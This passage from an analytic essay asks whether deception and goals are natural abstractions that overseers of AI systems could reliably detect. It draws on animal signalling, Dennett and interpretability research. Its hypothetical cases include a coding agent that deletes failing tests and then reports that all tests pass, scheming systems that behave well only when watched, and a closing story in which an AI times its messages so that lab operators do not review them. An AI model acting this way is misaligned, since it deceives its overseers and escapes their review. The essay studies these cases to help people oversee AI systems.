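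Apollo Research would not call the sycophantic answer strategic deception without evidence that it serves a goal, because sycophancy may be an artefact of the training data, like gender bias. However, Apollo does count it as strategic deception when a model's final goal is to seem aligned to its designers, a case it likens to sycophancy. Two chatbots could therefore give identical answers while only one of them is deceiving strategically.

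*Catch me if you can*, a study of how wild mice dodge, describes four levels of deception distinguished by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The first is fixed mimicry, such as the spots on some daisies that look like female flies. The second is an inborn response to a trigger, as when a mouse freezes at the smell of a predator. At the third level, an animal learns through reward to do something that misleads, without intending to mislead. A chatbot that merely learned to agree would fit this level. At the fourth, the animal intends to deceive. Training an AI system by reward could produce behaviour at the third or fourth level, and the two might look the same.

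Nearly everyone excludes honest mistakes from deception, but for different reasons. A healer who believes in a useless remedy and makes a living selling it meets the usual biological definition of deception, because his advice systematically misinforms his patients, and he gains while they lose. In the causal framework he does not deceive, because he believes what he says.

### The argument that the category is natural

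The argument for a natural category starts from the premise that agents whose interests differ exchange signals. This is hard to dispute, since animals, traders and colleagues all do it. Such signalling can last only if the agents' interests partly overlap. If a sender gained only when a receiver made bad predictions, the sender would have a reason to break any pattern the receiver learned to use, and the signals would soon mean nothing.

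The second premise is that some of these signals still mislead receivers who have had time to adapt. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which males advertise their quality to females. A female gets 2 points for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for declining. High-quality males always send a costly signal, and in one equilibrium some low-quality males send it too. A female who sees the signal sometimes mates and sometimes declines, which makes sense only if both options are worth 1 point on average. This happens when half of the signals come from low-quality males. Females still benefit from paying attention to the signal, because a male who doesn't send it is even less likely to be of high quality.

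If too many signals mislead, receivers ignore them and senders no longer benefit from them. But *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, notes that receivers may tolerate a high rate of false alarms if ignoring a real alarm could do them great harm and responding to a false one does them little. Some deception can therefore be a stable feature of the world.

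The third premise is that anyone who has to predict such agents benefits from tracking which signals mislead. Selection favours receivers that track this. According to *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, these receivers may come to ignore deceptive signals or recalibrate their responses to them. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* makes a similar point about counter-deception, which is how receivers anticipate deceptive behaviour.

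If these premises are true, many different minds will learn something about misleading signals, but they won't necessarily form a single concept of deception. A monkey could learn to distrust alarm calls near food, and separately to distrust a particular rival, without connecting the two. It may only need to track how reliable each signal is.

A general concept of deception becomes worth having when new kinds of signal keep appearing. Someone who receives a new type of message has no record of its reliability, but they can still ask whether the sender would benefit from being believed, whether the sender knows more than they do, and whether they could check the message. The answers help with both email scams and forged signatures. The case for having the concept is therefore stronger for minds that deal with inventive senders in many settings than for minds that face one or two familiar tricks.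 Any AI system that negotiates, reads the news or supervises other systems would be in the first group.

### The argument from differing definitions

A critic can reply that the definitions pick out different sets of events. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who suggests that we judge deception by comparison with human behaviour, and that there may be no single neat concept behind these judgements. Disagreement about borderline cases would not be a serious problem, just as disagreement about whether whales are fish doesn't show that "fish" names nothing. But biologists treat the firefly as a central example of deception, while Ward and his co-authors treat the war game as one. If specialists disagree about each other's central examples, they may be studying different things under one name.

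The boundary also seems to depend on norms. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", both may understand this as a polite way to say she doesn't want company. Someone who didn't know the convention would take it for a lie. This kind of norm doesn't prevent a shared concept, because the convention affects what the visitor will conclude, so anyone who wants to predict the visitor has reason to learn it.

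Skyrms and the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett suggest defining a signal's meaning by the situations in which sender and receiver both want it to work, which avoids appealing to anyone's duties. The firefly's flash means that a mate is present, because mates have a common interest in finding each other. A predator that sends the flash exploits this meaning, even if the males now expect some predators. On this view, deception cannot exist without honest communication.

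Other norms are harder to remove. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chief executive resigned for health reasons, and an employee who knows the board forced him out says nothing. Whether we call this silence deceptive may depend on whether we think the employee owed anyone the truth. An observer could know what everyone believed, and why, and still have no reason to classify such silences as we do.

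The formal definition leaves a similar choice open, which is the policy to compare S's behaviour with. In the war game, S intends to influence T compared with the honest policy, but not compared with a policy of always retreating. If T were never going to attack, S would average 2.9 points by always defending and 2.1 by always retreating, so it would have no reason to switch. Under this second comparison, S does not deceive T. Someone has to decide that honesty is the right comparison. That is easy in a simple game, but when an assistant summarises a long document, it isn't obvious what the honest policy would be, since every summary leaves something out.

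Philosophers who study natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone names them, disagree about what the members of a kind must share. If they must share an inner structure, as all gold atoms have 79 protons, then deception is not a kind, because nothing inside a deceptive firefly resembles what goes on in a fraudster. "Deception" would then be like "jade", a name that covers two different minerals. If it is enough that some process keeps a cluster of properties together, as in a biological species, deception is more plausibly a kind. That process would be feedback, in which misleading others benefits the deceiver, so the behaviour recurs and receivers adjust to it.

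The second view is the relevant one for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about which summaries help with prediction. Studying the firefly does help predict some things about the fraudster. Both kinds of deception depend on most other senders being honest, work less well as targets become more suspicious, and tend to disappear when they no longer benefit the deceiver. But a fraudster who thinks someone suspects him may destroy documents or change his story, which nothing about fireflies would lead one to expect. Such predictions hold only for agents that keep track of what others believe. So there are probably two useful categories, a broad one that includes the firefly and a narrower one for deception that adapts to the target's beliefs. The narrower one is much closer to what overseers worry about.

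### What the definitions have in common

The definitions do agree that in deception one agent's behaviour makes, or tends to make, another act as though something false were true, and that this effect is part of why the behaviour occurs. Philosophers explain the behaviour by an intention, and Apollo by an outcome that the deceiver is trying to bring about. In biology the explanation is natural selection, and in causal games the test is whether the deceiver would change its policy if the effect were guaranteed. What the definitions share excludes ordinary honest mistakes, since their misleading effect is not part of why people make them. It includes successful bluffs and true but misleading statements, and it does not settle the case of the employee who says nothing.

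This agreement would be stronger evidence if the fields had worked independently. Artiga and Paternotte observe that biologists have drawn on intuitions about human deception from the start, and their own account, like Krstić's, was meant to cover both humans and animals. Still, biologists kept the requirement that separates deception from accident because they needed it to explain why some misleading signals persist and others don't. That kind of reason would apply to any mind trying to predict the same animals.

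An overseer who wants to use the core has to know why a behaviour occurs, which is usually harder to observe than whether it misleads. For example, when the coding agent deleted a failing test and then reported that the program passed all its tests, the report was misleading whatever the agent's reason for writing it. It was also deception of the narrower kind if the agent wrote it to avoid a correction, because then its effect on the overseer explains why the agent wrote it. The effect doesn't explain the report if the agent would have written the same sentence whatever the overseer concluded from it, perhaps because its reports always end that way.

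## Goals as a pattern behind behaviour

Whether the coding agent's report was deceptive depends on what the agent was trying to achieve. Suppose for now that the agent hides nothing and an overseer can watch everything it does for as long as they like. A second observer studying the same agent independently might still attribute a different goal to it, or no goal.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out in detail the philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential account of what attributing a goal involves. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics, as one might for a rock sliding down a slope. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people deal with a computer. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe,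 given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If you throw a brick at someone, you can use the intentional stance to predict at once that they will duck, whereas you could never work this out in time from the light reaching their eyes and the signals in their nerves.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. This makes agency partly relative to the observer. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict us from physics alone and would not need to think of us as wanting anything. But he thought they would be missing something objective.

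### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used frames of 900 printed dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, making five black bars. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. If one dot in a hundred is the wrong colour, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, it needs about 730, and if half are wrong, it saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Creatures with other senses might therefore notice real patterns that we overlook.

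He then applied the idea to a chess player. In the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell of a grid is on or off, and one rule determines its next state from its eight neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, so one could also build a chess program. To predict what the grid will do next, you could apply the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. You could also assume that the configuration is trying to win, and look for White's best move. This would take far less computation, though you would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it.

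Dennett called this view mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett thought the pattern in behaviour was real either way, so his view leaves open what researchers will find inside a neural network.

### A goal as a latent variable

Dennett's test is about when one observer gains by attributing a goal. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires different observers to arrive at the same goal. We can state this requirement using the two conditions from Wentworth and Lorell. Let the observables X₁ and X₂ be two separate episodes of an agent's behaviour, and let G be the agent's goal. G mediates if knowing it makes the episodes independent, and it is redundant if we can infer it from either episode alone.

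A thermostat meets both conditions fairly well. Suppose a hotel sets its room thermostats to 18, 19, 20 or 21°C, equally often, so a new guest has 2 bits of uncertainty about the setting. The observables are one room's records for Monday and Tuesday, which show the temperature and when the heating was on. If the room passed through the whole range on both days, either record reveals the setting. Once the guest knows the setting, Monday's record doesn't help them predict how the heating will respond to a given temperature on Tuesday. But a goal is redundant only across episodes in which different goals would lead to different behaviour. If the room stayed below 18°C all day, the heating would have stayed on at any of the four settings, so that day's record leaves the guest with the full 2 bits of uncertainty.

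The thermostat's setting is a natural latent, but we could just as well call it a switching point as a goal. A clerk's handwriting also connects two letters and is recoverable from either, and nobody would call it a goal. So the two conditions identify stable features of an agent but don't distinguish goals from the rest. A goal seems special because it predicts how the agent will change its behaviour to bring about the same result when circumstances change. A thermostat has only one way to respond, so there is little such change to predict.

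Suppose a website offers some chess programs that play to win and others that play to lose, so that beginners can beat them. One complete game is usually enough to tell which kind you are facing. But even once you know the program's aim, two of its games are not independent, because the first is also evidence of how strong the program is and which openings it favours. The aim is therefore redundant but not a mediator, like the majority result of a thousand coin flips. A mediator would also have to include the program's strength and style, and estimating those takes many games, so, as with the die, it helps to treat two large batches of games as the observables.

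Theorem 1 then implies that any variable that mediates between the batches also determines the program's aim, up to a small error. So if a Martian's model explains what the two batches have in common, it contains the information about the program's aim, even if he never thinks of the program as wanting anything. But extracting the aim from a model of trillions of cells may be hopeless in practice.

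### When two good interpretations disagree

Dennett did not expect all observers to agree. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, and each treats their own mistakes as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may have been right just as often when Brown was wrong, for example about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. There may be no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve. Dennett thought that in such a case no deeper fact would show which of them had found Ella's real beliefs.

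The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of this kind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Two natural latents over the same observables are related in this way. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed, since Brown and Jones would sometimes bet on different outcomes. Theorem 2 can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to the observables. An overseer can't dismiss disagreements like Brown and Jones's as rare, because the actions that matter most may be rare too.

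Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on jbkjr's post. People who argue that AI is dangerous often predict that a system will do something it has never done. Even if attributing a goal to the system has predicted its behaviour so far, that alone doesn't explain why the attribution should keep working in a very different situation. jbkjr replied that we can demand a model that also predicts well in new situations, but conceded that building one takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed.

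### One behaviour, many goals

An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how it pursues it, and an observer has to infer both at once. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how badly this inference can fail. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule for acting). A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

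For example, a simplified coding agent might submit the program when all the tests pass and delete any test that fails. Each row of this table gives a pair that fits this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for submitting after a pass and for deleting after a failure, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for those same two actions, 0 for anything else |
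| Performs those two actions whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Plans well | A report with no failed tests |
| Plans badly, and mistakes deleting a test for repairing the fault | A working program |

The top three rows follow a method that works for any policy. An overseer would care most about the bottom two, which call for quite different corrections.

When theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's. The pairs in the top three rows consist of the policy and a few short instructions, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be. A pair that matched human judgement would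 also have to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes its description longer, though they offer this step as a conjecture.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent that wants a clean report and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates clean reports and always does the opposite of what would achieve its goal. Describing the second agent takes only a few more instructions. These results assume a reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no settled definition here. Without this assumption, one could design a language in which a single character stood for the agent's true goal and planning method.

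More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. R badly fails the redundancy condition above, since the observer can't work it out even from all the episodes together.

I think this weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it first seems to. The shortest description of a good chess program's play probably contains a search for moves that lead to checkmate. The pair with no reward still contains this search, in the planner. Observers who compress the program's behaviour could therefore find the same structure and disagree only about whether to call part of it a goal. The result is more troubling for an agent that makes systematic mistakes, because its overseer needs to separate what it wants from what it gets wrong. Real overseers have seen the agent act in only some situations, so they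 can still learn from cases where the bottom two rows predict different actions.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. If so, agreement among humans is weak evidence that non-human minds would agree too. An AI system might acquire the same assumptions from the judgements people express in writing, but its concept of a goal would depend on its contact with humans.

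### Whether agents depend on the observer

An observer has to decide what counts as the agent before asking what it wants. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the choices together a reference frame.

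The boundary of a person wielding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model of it. One can say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room to be at 20°C, so some principle is needed to decide which goals are meaningful. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule, always responding the same way to 18°C, is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

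Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they give a philosophical argument and no formal proof. Observers who use different frames can still agree. A train's speed depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but each observer can calculate what the other will measure. Abel and colleagues also suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on this kind of pressure to predict well. If the pressure is strong enough, different minds will mostly choose similar frames and have little reason to attribute desires to a rock.

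People can agree about a goal while disagreeing about what the agent is. An economist may model an ant colony as a market, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. All three would expect the foragers to find a new route if someone blocked the old one.

A critic of how AI safety researchers talk about agents goes further and denies that agency is a natural kind. The critic sees people as bundles of impulses, emotions and habits, and "agent" as a convenient summary that may mislead us when we apply it to AI systems. The critic compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections, and "same person" stops being a reliable summary of those facts in unusual cases.

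The critic worries most that treating agency as a basic category leads people to expect all real agents to end up maximising a single utility function, a numerical ranking of every outcome. The usual argument is that anyone with inconsistent preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but leave them worse off. But this assumes that an agent can rank any two options. Someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and a good lawyer. They can avoid the pump without ranking writing against law, by never giving up their current career for anything that isn't strictly better.

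Readers of this argument made several replies:

- One asked what "natural kind" meant. If it means a concept that is useful in science, as it does for Quine, then agency qualifies as well as many concepts in biology do.
- The same reader said that the attack on utility functions concerned rationality, and that one can explain agency without mentioning them.
- Another argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for creatures that move, sense and manipulate things. He agreed that real agents are loose bundles of learned rules, and guessed that a utility function that matched an animal's behaviour exactly would be at least about as complex as its genome.
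- A third found it useful to think of AI systems as driven by goals when working out how they might go wrong, and pointed out that companies have an economic incentive to build such systems.
- Another doubted that the many uses of "agent" refer to one thing, since something can be an agent in one sense and not in another.

The critic answered that something isn't an agent just because treating it as one is useful for safety. The physicist Leo Szilard is supposed to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This may have made them more careful, even though uranium isn't an agent.

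The first reply seems right for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis requires a concept that helps many minds make predictions, and such a concept can have blurred edges. But the uranium example shows that a description can be useful without predicting better than physics would. The critic is also probably right that the shared concept, if there is one, is looser than a utility function, since a utility function as long as a genome would be a poor summary of an animal.

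### Tests for agents and measures of their goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the intended side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse reaches it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this from repeated trials, the mouse will change direction, which is the evidence that it is an agent.

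The same kind of experiment can distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter arranges that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change how every variable in the model behaves, and the agent must learn of each change and respond in the best possible way. The procedure also starts from a given set of variables, so its results still depend on the choice of frame. Assuming best responses largely removes the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it rules out agents that make systematic mistakes.

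Under this definition, a thermostat is an agent only when one includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would work that way. Likewise, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally doesn't count as an agent on its own once training is over, though the training process does. A language model that changes its plan after reading that a tool now works differently seems to meet a version of the definition without further training. Whether it does depends on whether one treats the message as an ordinary input or as a change in how the model's actions affect the world.

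MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure in place of a yes-or-no test, and base it on Dennett's idea. A system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps to predict its choices. They consider every level of success that an agent could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything more about the agent. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real choices and compare it with blind guessing. For a single choice among n options, the score is

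average log₂ of the probability given to the actual choice − log₂(1/n)

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.72 bits, and guessing gives −1 bit, so the score is 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit. The score is also a saving in Dennett's sense. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time needs 1,000 bits to list a thousand of the first mouse's choices, but only about 722 if they assume it usually goes for the cheese.

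A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give it a negative score if it does worse than chance at reaching the cheese. This separates seeking from avoiding, but it can't identify an agent that wants the cheese and plans in a way that leads away from it.

They tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the score for the agent's actual goal also fell, because more policies would have reached a larger area by accident. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so an observer would have concluded that it wanted only those squares, a narrower goal than the one its designers had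 given it.

The measure depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. If the observer counts an agent's own actions as its goal, any agent that acts without randomness gets the top score, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would tell us little. The score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out something the agent is pursuing. The measure also can't always separate means from ends. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could in principle distinguish means from ends, but they require much more control over the agent's surroundings.

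### Which agents have goals that others could find

The claim that goals are natural abstractions is most plausible for agents that reach the same result by different means in many situations, and whose mistakes are mostly random. A strong chess program is a clear example. An observer who predicted its moves from habits would need a separate rule for almost every position, while one who assumed that it plays to win could use that assumption in all of them.

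Observers can easily agree on the thermostat's setting, but calling it a goal adds little. jbkjr reports Dennett's observation that the same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to them. Nothing inside the mechanism ties it to temperature in particular. A device with several ways of sensing and changing temperature is harder to transfer to another job, and fewer goals fit what it does. This suggests that goals may become better defined as systems acquire richer connections to the world, but Dennett's argument is about how we interpret such systems and doesn't establish that they will pursue one consistent goal.

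The claim is only roughly true of people, and probably of current language models too. Observers may agree that someone wants to keep their job, or that an assistant tries to finish its tasks, and still disagree about the details, as Brown and Jones did about Ella. The disagreement gets worse when the person or model makes systematic mistakes, because one observer may attribute them to a strange goal and another to a bias in pursuing a familiar one.

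An overseer could learn more about the coding agent by changing its circumstances. If they tell it that the graders will run their own copy of the tests, an agent that deletes tests to improve its score should stop, while one that deletes them out of habit will probably continue. They could also give it a faulty test that a correct program would fail. An agent whose goal is a clean report might change the program to pass the test, while one whose goal is a working program should point out the fault. If the agent's choices in such cases follow no consistent aim, a list of its habits will predict its behaviour better than any goal would.

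## Intentions hidden from an overseer

An overseer who varies an agent's circumstances learns little about its goal if the agent can tell what the overseer is looking for. An agent that recognises a test can behave as a loyal agent would until the test ends. AI safety researchers call a system "scheming" if it pretends to serve its overseers while pursuing another goal and waiting for a chance to act on that goal unseen. Such an intention is the hardest case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the agent has a reason to remove the evidence others could use to infer it.

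### What concealment does to redundancy

In this invented example, an AI system is either loyal or scheming, and its overseer considers the two equally likely, so the overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty. A loyal system never misbehaves. A scheming one has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving in each episode that the overseer watches. The observables are two separate batches of episodes, and the latent variable is the system's type.

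The type mediates exactly, because once the overseer knows it, one batch gives no further information about how much misbehaviour to expect in the other. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. If the system misbehaves even once, the overseer knows that it is scheming. If a batch of n episodes is clean, some doubt remains, because a scheming system would produce a clean batch with probability q = 0.99ⁿ. The overseer's probability that the system is scheming then falls from 1/2 to q/(1 + q). A clean batch has an overall probability of (1 + q)/2, so the average uncertainty left is

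H(type | batch) = (1 + q)/2 · h(q/(1 + q))

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The table gives the results for this system and for two that hide their intentions better.

| How often a scheming system misbehaves while watched | Episodes in a batch | Probability of scheming after a clean batch | Average uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 27% | 0.57 bits |
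| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.7% | 0.03 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 49% | 0.98 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.03 bits |
| Never | Any number | 50% | 1 bit |

Theorem 1 also uses these figures to limit how far other observers' models can differ. When each batch leaves about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the system's type, any variable that mediates exactly between the batches determines the type to within about 0.06 bits (2 × 0.03). When each batch leaves 0.57 bits, the bound is about 1.1 bits, which guarantees nothing because the type contains less information than that.

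If a scheming system never misbehaves while watched, its records look the same as a loyal system's. The system's type still mediates between the batches, but only trivially, because it explains nothing about how they are related and a constant would mediate just as well. An observer who had never thought of scheming would predict the watched episodes as accurately as one who suspected it everywhere, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the two to arrive at the same variable.

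As with the die under the cup, the overseer can understand what scheming is without knowing whether this system is scheming. But unlike a die, or a gas whose temperature can be measured in one part of its container, a scheming system can respond to the overseer's methods to hide its intentions.

The 1% rate could come from mistakes. Suppose that a scheming system misbehaves half the time when it believes nobody is watching, and that it mistakes one in 50 watched episodes for unwatched ones. It then misbehaves in 1% of watched episodes. If a more capable system with the same intention mistakes only one in 5,000, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the overseer needs a hundred times as many episodes to see the same amount of misbehaviour. An overseer can push the rate back up by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Punishing the misbehaviour they see may not help, because the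 visible rate will fall whether the system becomes loyal or gets better at recognising tests.

### Looking inside the network

An AI system's overseer can also record the system's activations, which are observables too. An intention that affects what a network does must also affect what it computes. That effect might appear in many places, such as several layers or several points in a long text. If the overseer could read the intention from any one of them, redundancy would hold inside the network even though it fails for behaviour.

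A scheming system and a loyal one would act differently in some situation, so their networks can't be identical. But while an overseer is watching, the part of the network that would produce the misbehaviour may be inactive. Even if the activations contain information that distinguishes the two systems, extracting it could be as infeasible as inverting a one-way permutation.

Reading an intention from activations means connecting an intentional description of a system to an algorithmic one. An intentional description attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to the system, as in "the agent wants to avoid a correction". An algorithmic description specifies how the system computes its outputs, as in "this weighted sum of activations in layer 20 is above 3". Interpretability researchers have mostly worked on algorithmic descriptions. Some critics say these researchers assume too readily that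 each intentional state will match something simple in the network.

In some chat models, a single direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted sum of them, seems to reliably trigger refusals. An overseer can therefore check whether the model has decided to refuse by computing one number. Scheming would be a good candidate for a natural latent if it had such a direction.

An intention might instead consist of several simpler states. To deceive its overseer strategically, the coding agent would need a model of its own situation, including whether this is a test, and a model of what the overseer believes. It would probably also need a goal that extends beyond the current task and a way to hide its reasoning. Each of these might match a separate variable. But an honest agent needs some of them too, just as a good teacher keeps track of what pupils wrongly believe. An alarm triggered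 whenever a model considered its user's beliefs would go off constantly, so the overseer would have to know how the states combine.

The network might also represent the same state several times, with a different mechanism for each way of phrasing a question. Redundancy in Wentworth and Lorell's sense requires each observable to reveal the variable every time, so these mechanisms would not qualify. A probe that had found only one of them would miss the intention whenever the network used another.

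The most difficult possibility is that the state is tacit, meaning that the behaviour has a regular pattern but no common cause inside the system. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that works by tree search. It looks through its possible moves, the replies to each and so on, and picks the move that leads to the best position. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let the piece behind it attack. An opponent who notices this can plan for it. But the program needs no variable for discovered attacks, because each one may come from a separate search that favoured it.

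A more extreme example is a system that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Some of the answers might be lies by any outside standard, but a classifier would find no pattern in how the table stores them. Nobody could build a complete table for a language model, since even one for GPT-3, an early large model, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Smith and colleagues don't find it very plausible that language models work like the chess program either. They use the program to show that a pattern in behaviour can exist without a shared mechanism, and suggest that a model that reasons in activations instead of words might have something in common with it.

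If intentions are tacit, looking for the part of a network that contains them may be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those places are organised, not another building alongside them. Similarly, someone could inspect every component of a network and still ask which one holds the intention to deceive.

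One reader of this argument thought that "category mistake" was too strong. The reader pointed out that even a tree search has some algorithm for recognising good moves, though the algorithm may have no simple description. In the worst case the whole network implements the intention, and showing that one half of it does would be progress. A defender replied that if only the whole network implements an intention, looking for the intention in a part is a mistake. But he agreed that some intentional states may have simple counterparts, and objected only to assuming that every important one does. Their remaining disagreement is mostly empirical.

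A tacit state could still be a natural latent. No single molecule stores the temperature of a gas, but one can work it out from any small region. Redundancy requires that some function of the activations reveal the intention, but the network need not compute that function. The difficulty is finding that function. With the chess program, a researcher can look at the board, pick out the discovered attacks, and check whether the program's internal states had anything in common at those moments. With a system that never misbehaves while watched, the researcher has no outward sign of the intention to look for, and so doesn't know which episodes to compare.

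This lack of labelled examples is the main obstacle Smith and colleagues identify. Testing a deception detector requires clearly deceptive cases and clearly honest ones, and they argue that researchers don't yet have enough of either to work with. The best examples in 2025 came from models that stated their deceptive plans in a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Those models struggled to carry out complex plans without writing them down. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise words about deception, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing such words.

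### A plan that deceives although no thought does

Suppose overseers solve this problem and build a detector for thoughts about deceiving people. They might then train an AI system until it has no such thoughts. One sceptic of this plan argues that the system could still deceive them, and illustrates this with a deliberately detailed story.

In the story, an AI system is designing something like a bacterium, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory that people operate. Training has left it with an internal censor, which shuts down any thought that resembles deception, including thoughts about how the operators review its messages. The system then goes through these steps:

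1. It prepares instructions that are longer than any it has sent before, and checks the plan for flaws using a method that training has recently rewarded. It finds that very long messages have delayed the laboratory, and estimates a chance of more than 1% that this one will stop work for 200 years. The real cause of the delays is that operators read long messages and decide whether to discard them. The system doesn't remember any rejections, because its designers kept those cases out of its training.
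2. The censor would block the question of how to avoid a review, but not the question of how to avoid a delay. The system finds that delays depend on how long and how unfamiliar a message is, and also on the style of the questions that operators asked that day.
3. This brings it close to thinking about the operators, so the censor interrupts. A process that monitors the system's own reasoning detects only that the work has stalled. It tries another general method, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there.
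4. The abstract form is a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines. Some of the points stand for operators, and some of the weights for how likely they are to check a message carefully. The censor has never dealt with graphs. If it blocked this kind of reasoning, it might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route data through a network.
5. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen much smaller requests first, and then the long message on a particular weekday.

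None of these steps represents deceiving anyone, and each method is useful for honest work. But the plan has the features that definitions of deception share: it leads the operators to treat an unusual message as routine, and the system chose it for that effect. If the operators were going to approve the message promptly anyway, the system would have had no reason to wait for the right weekday.

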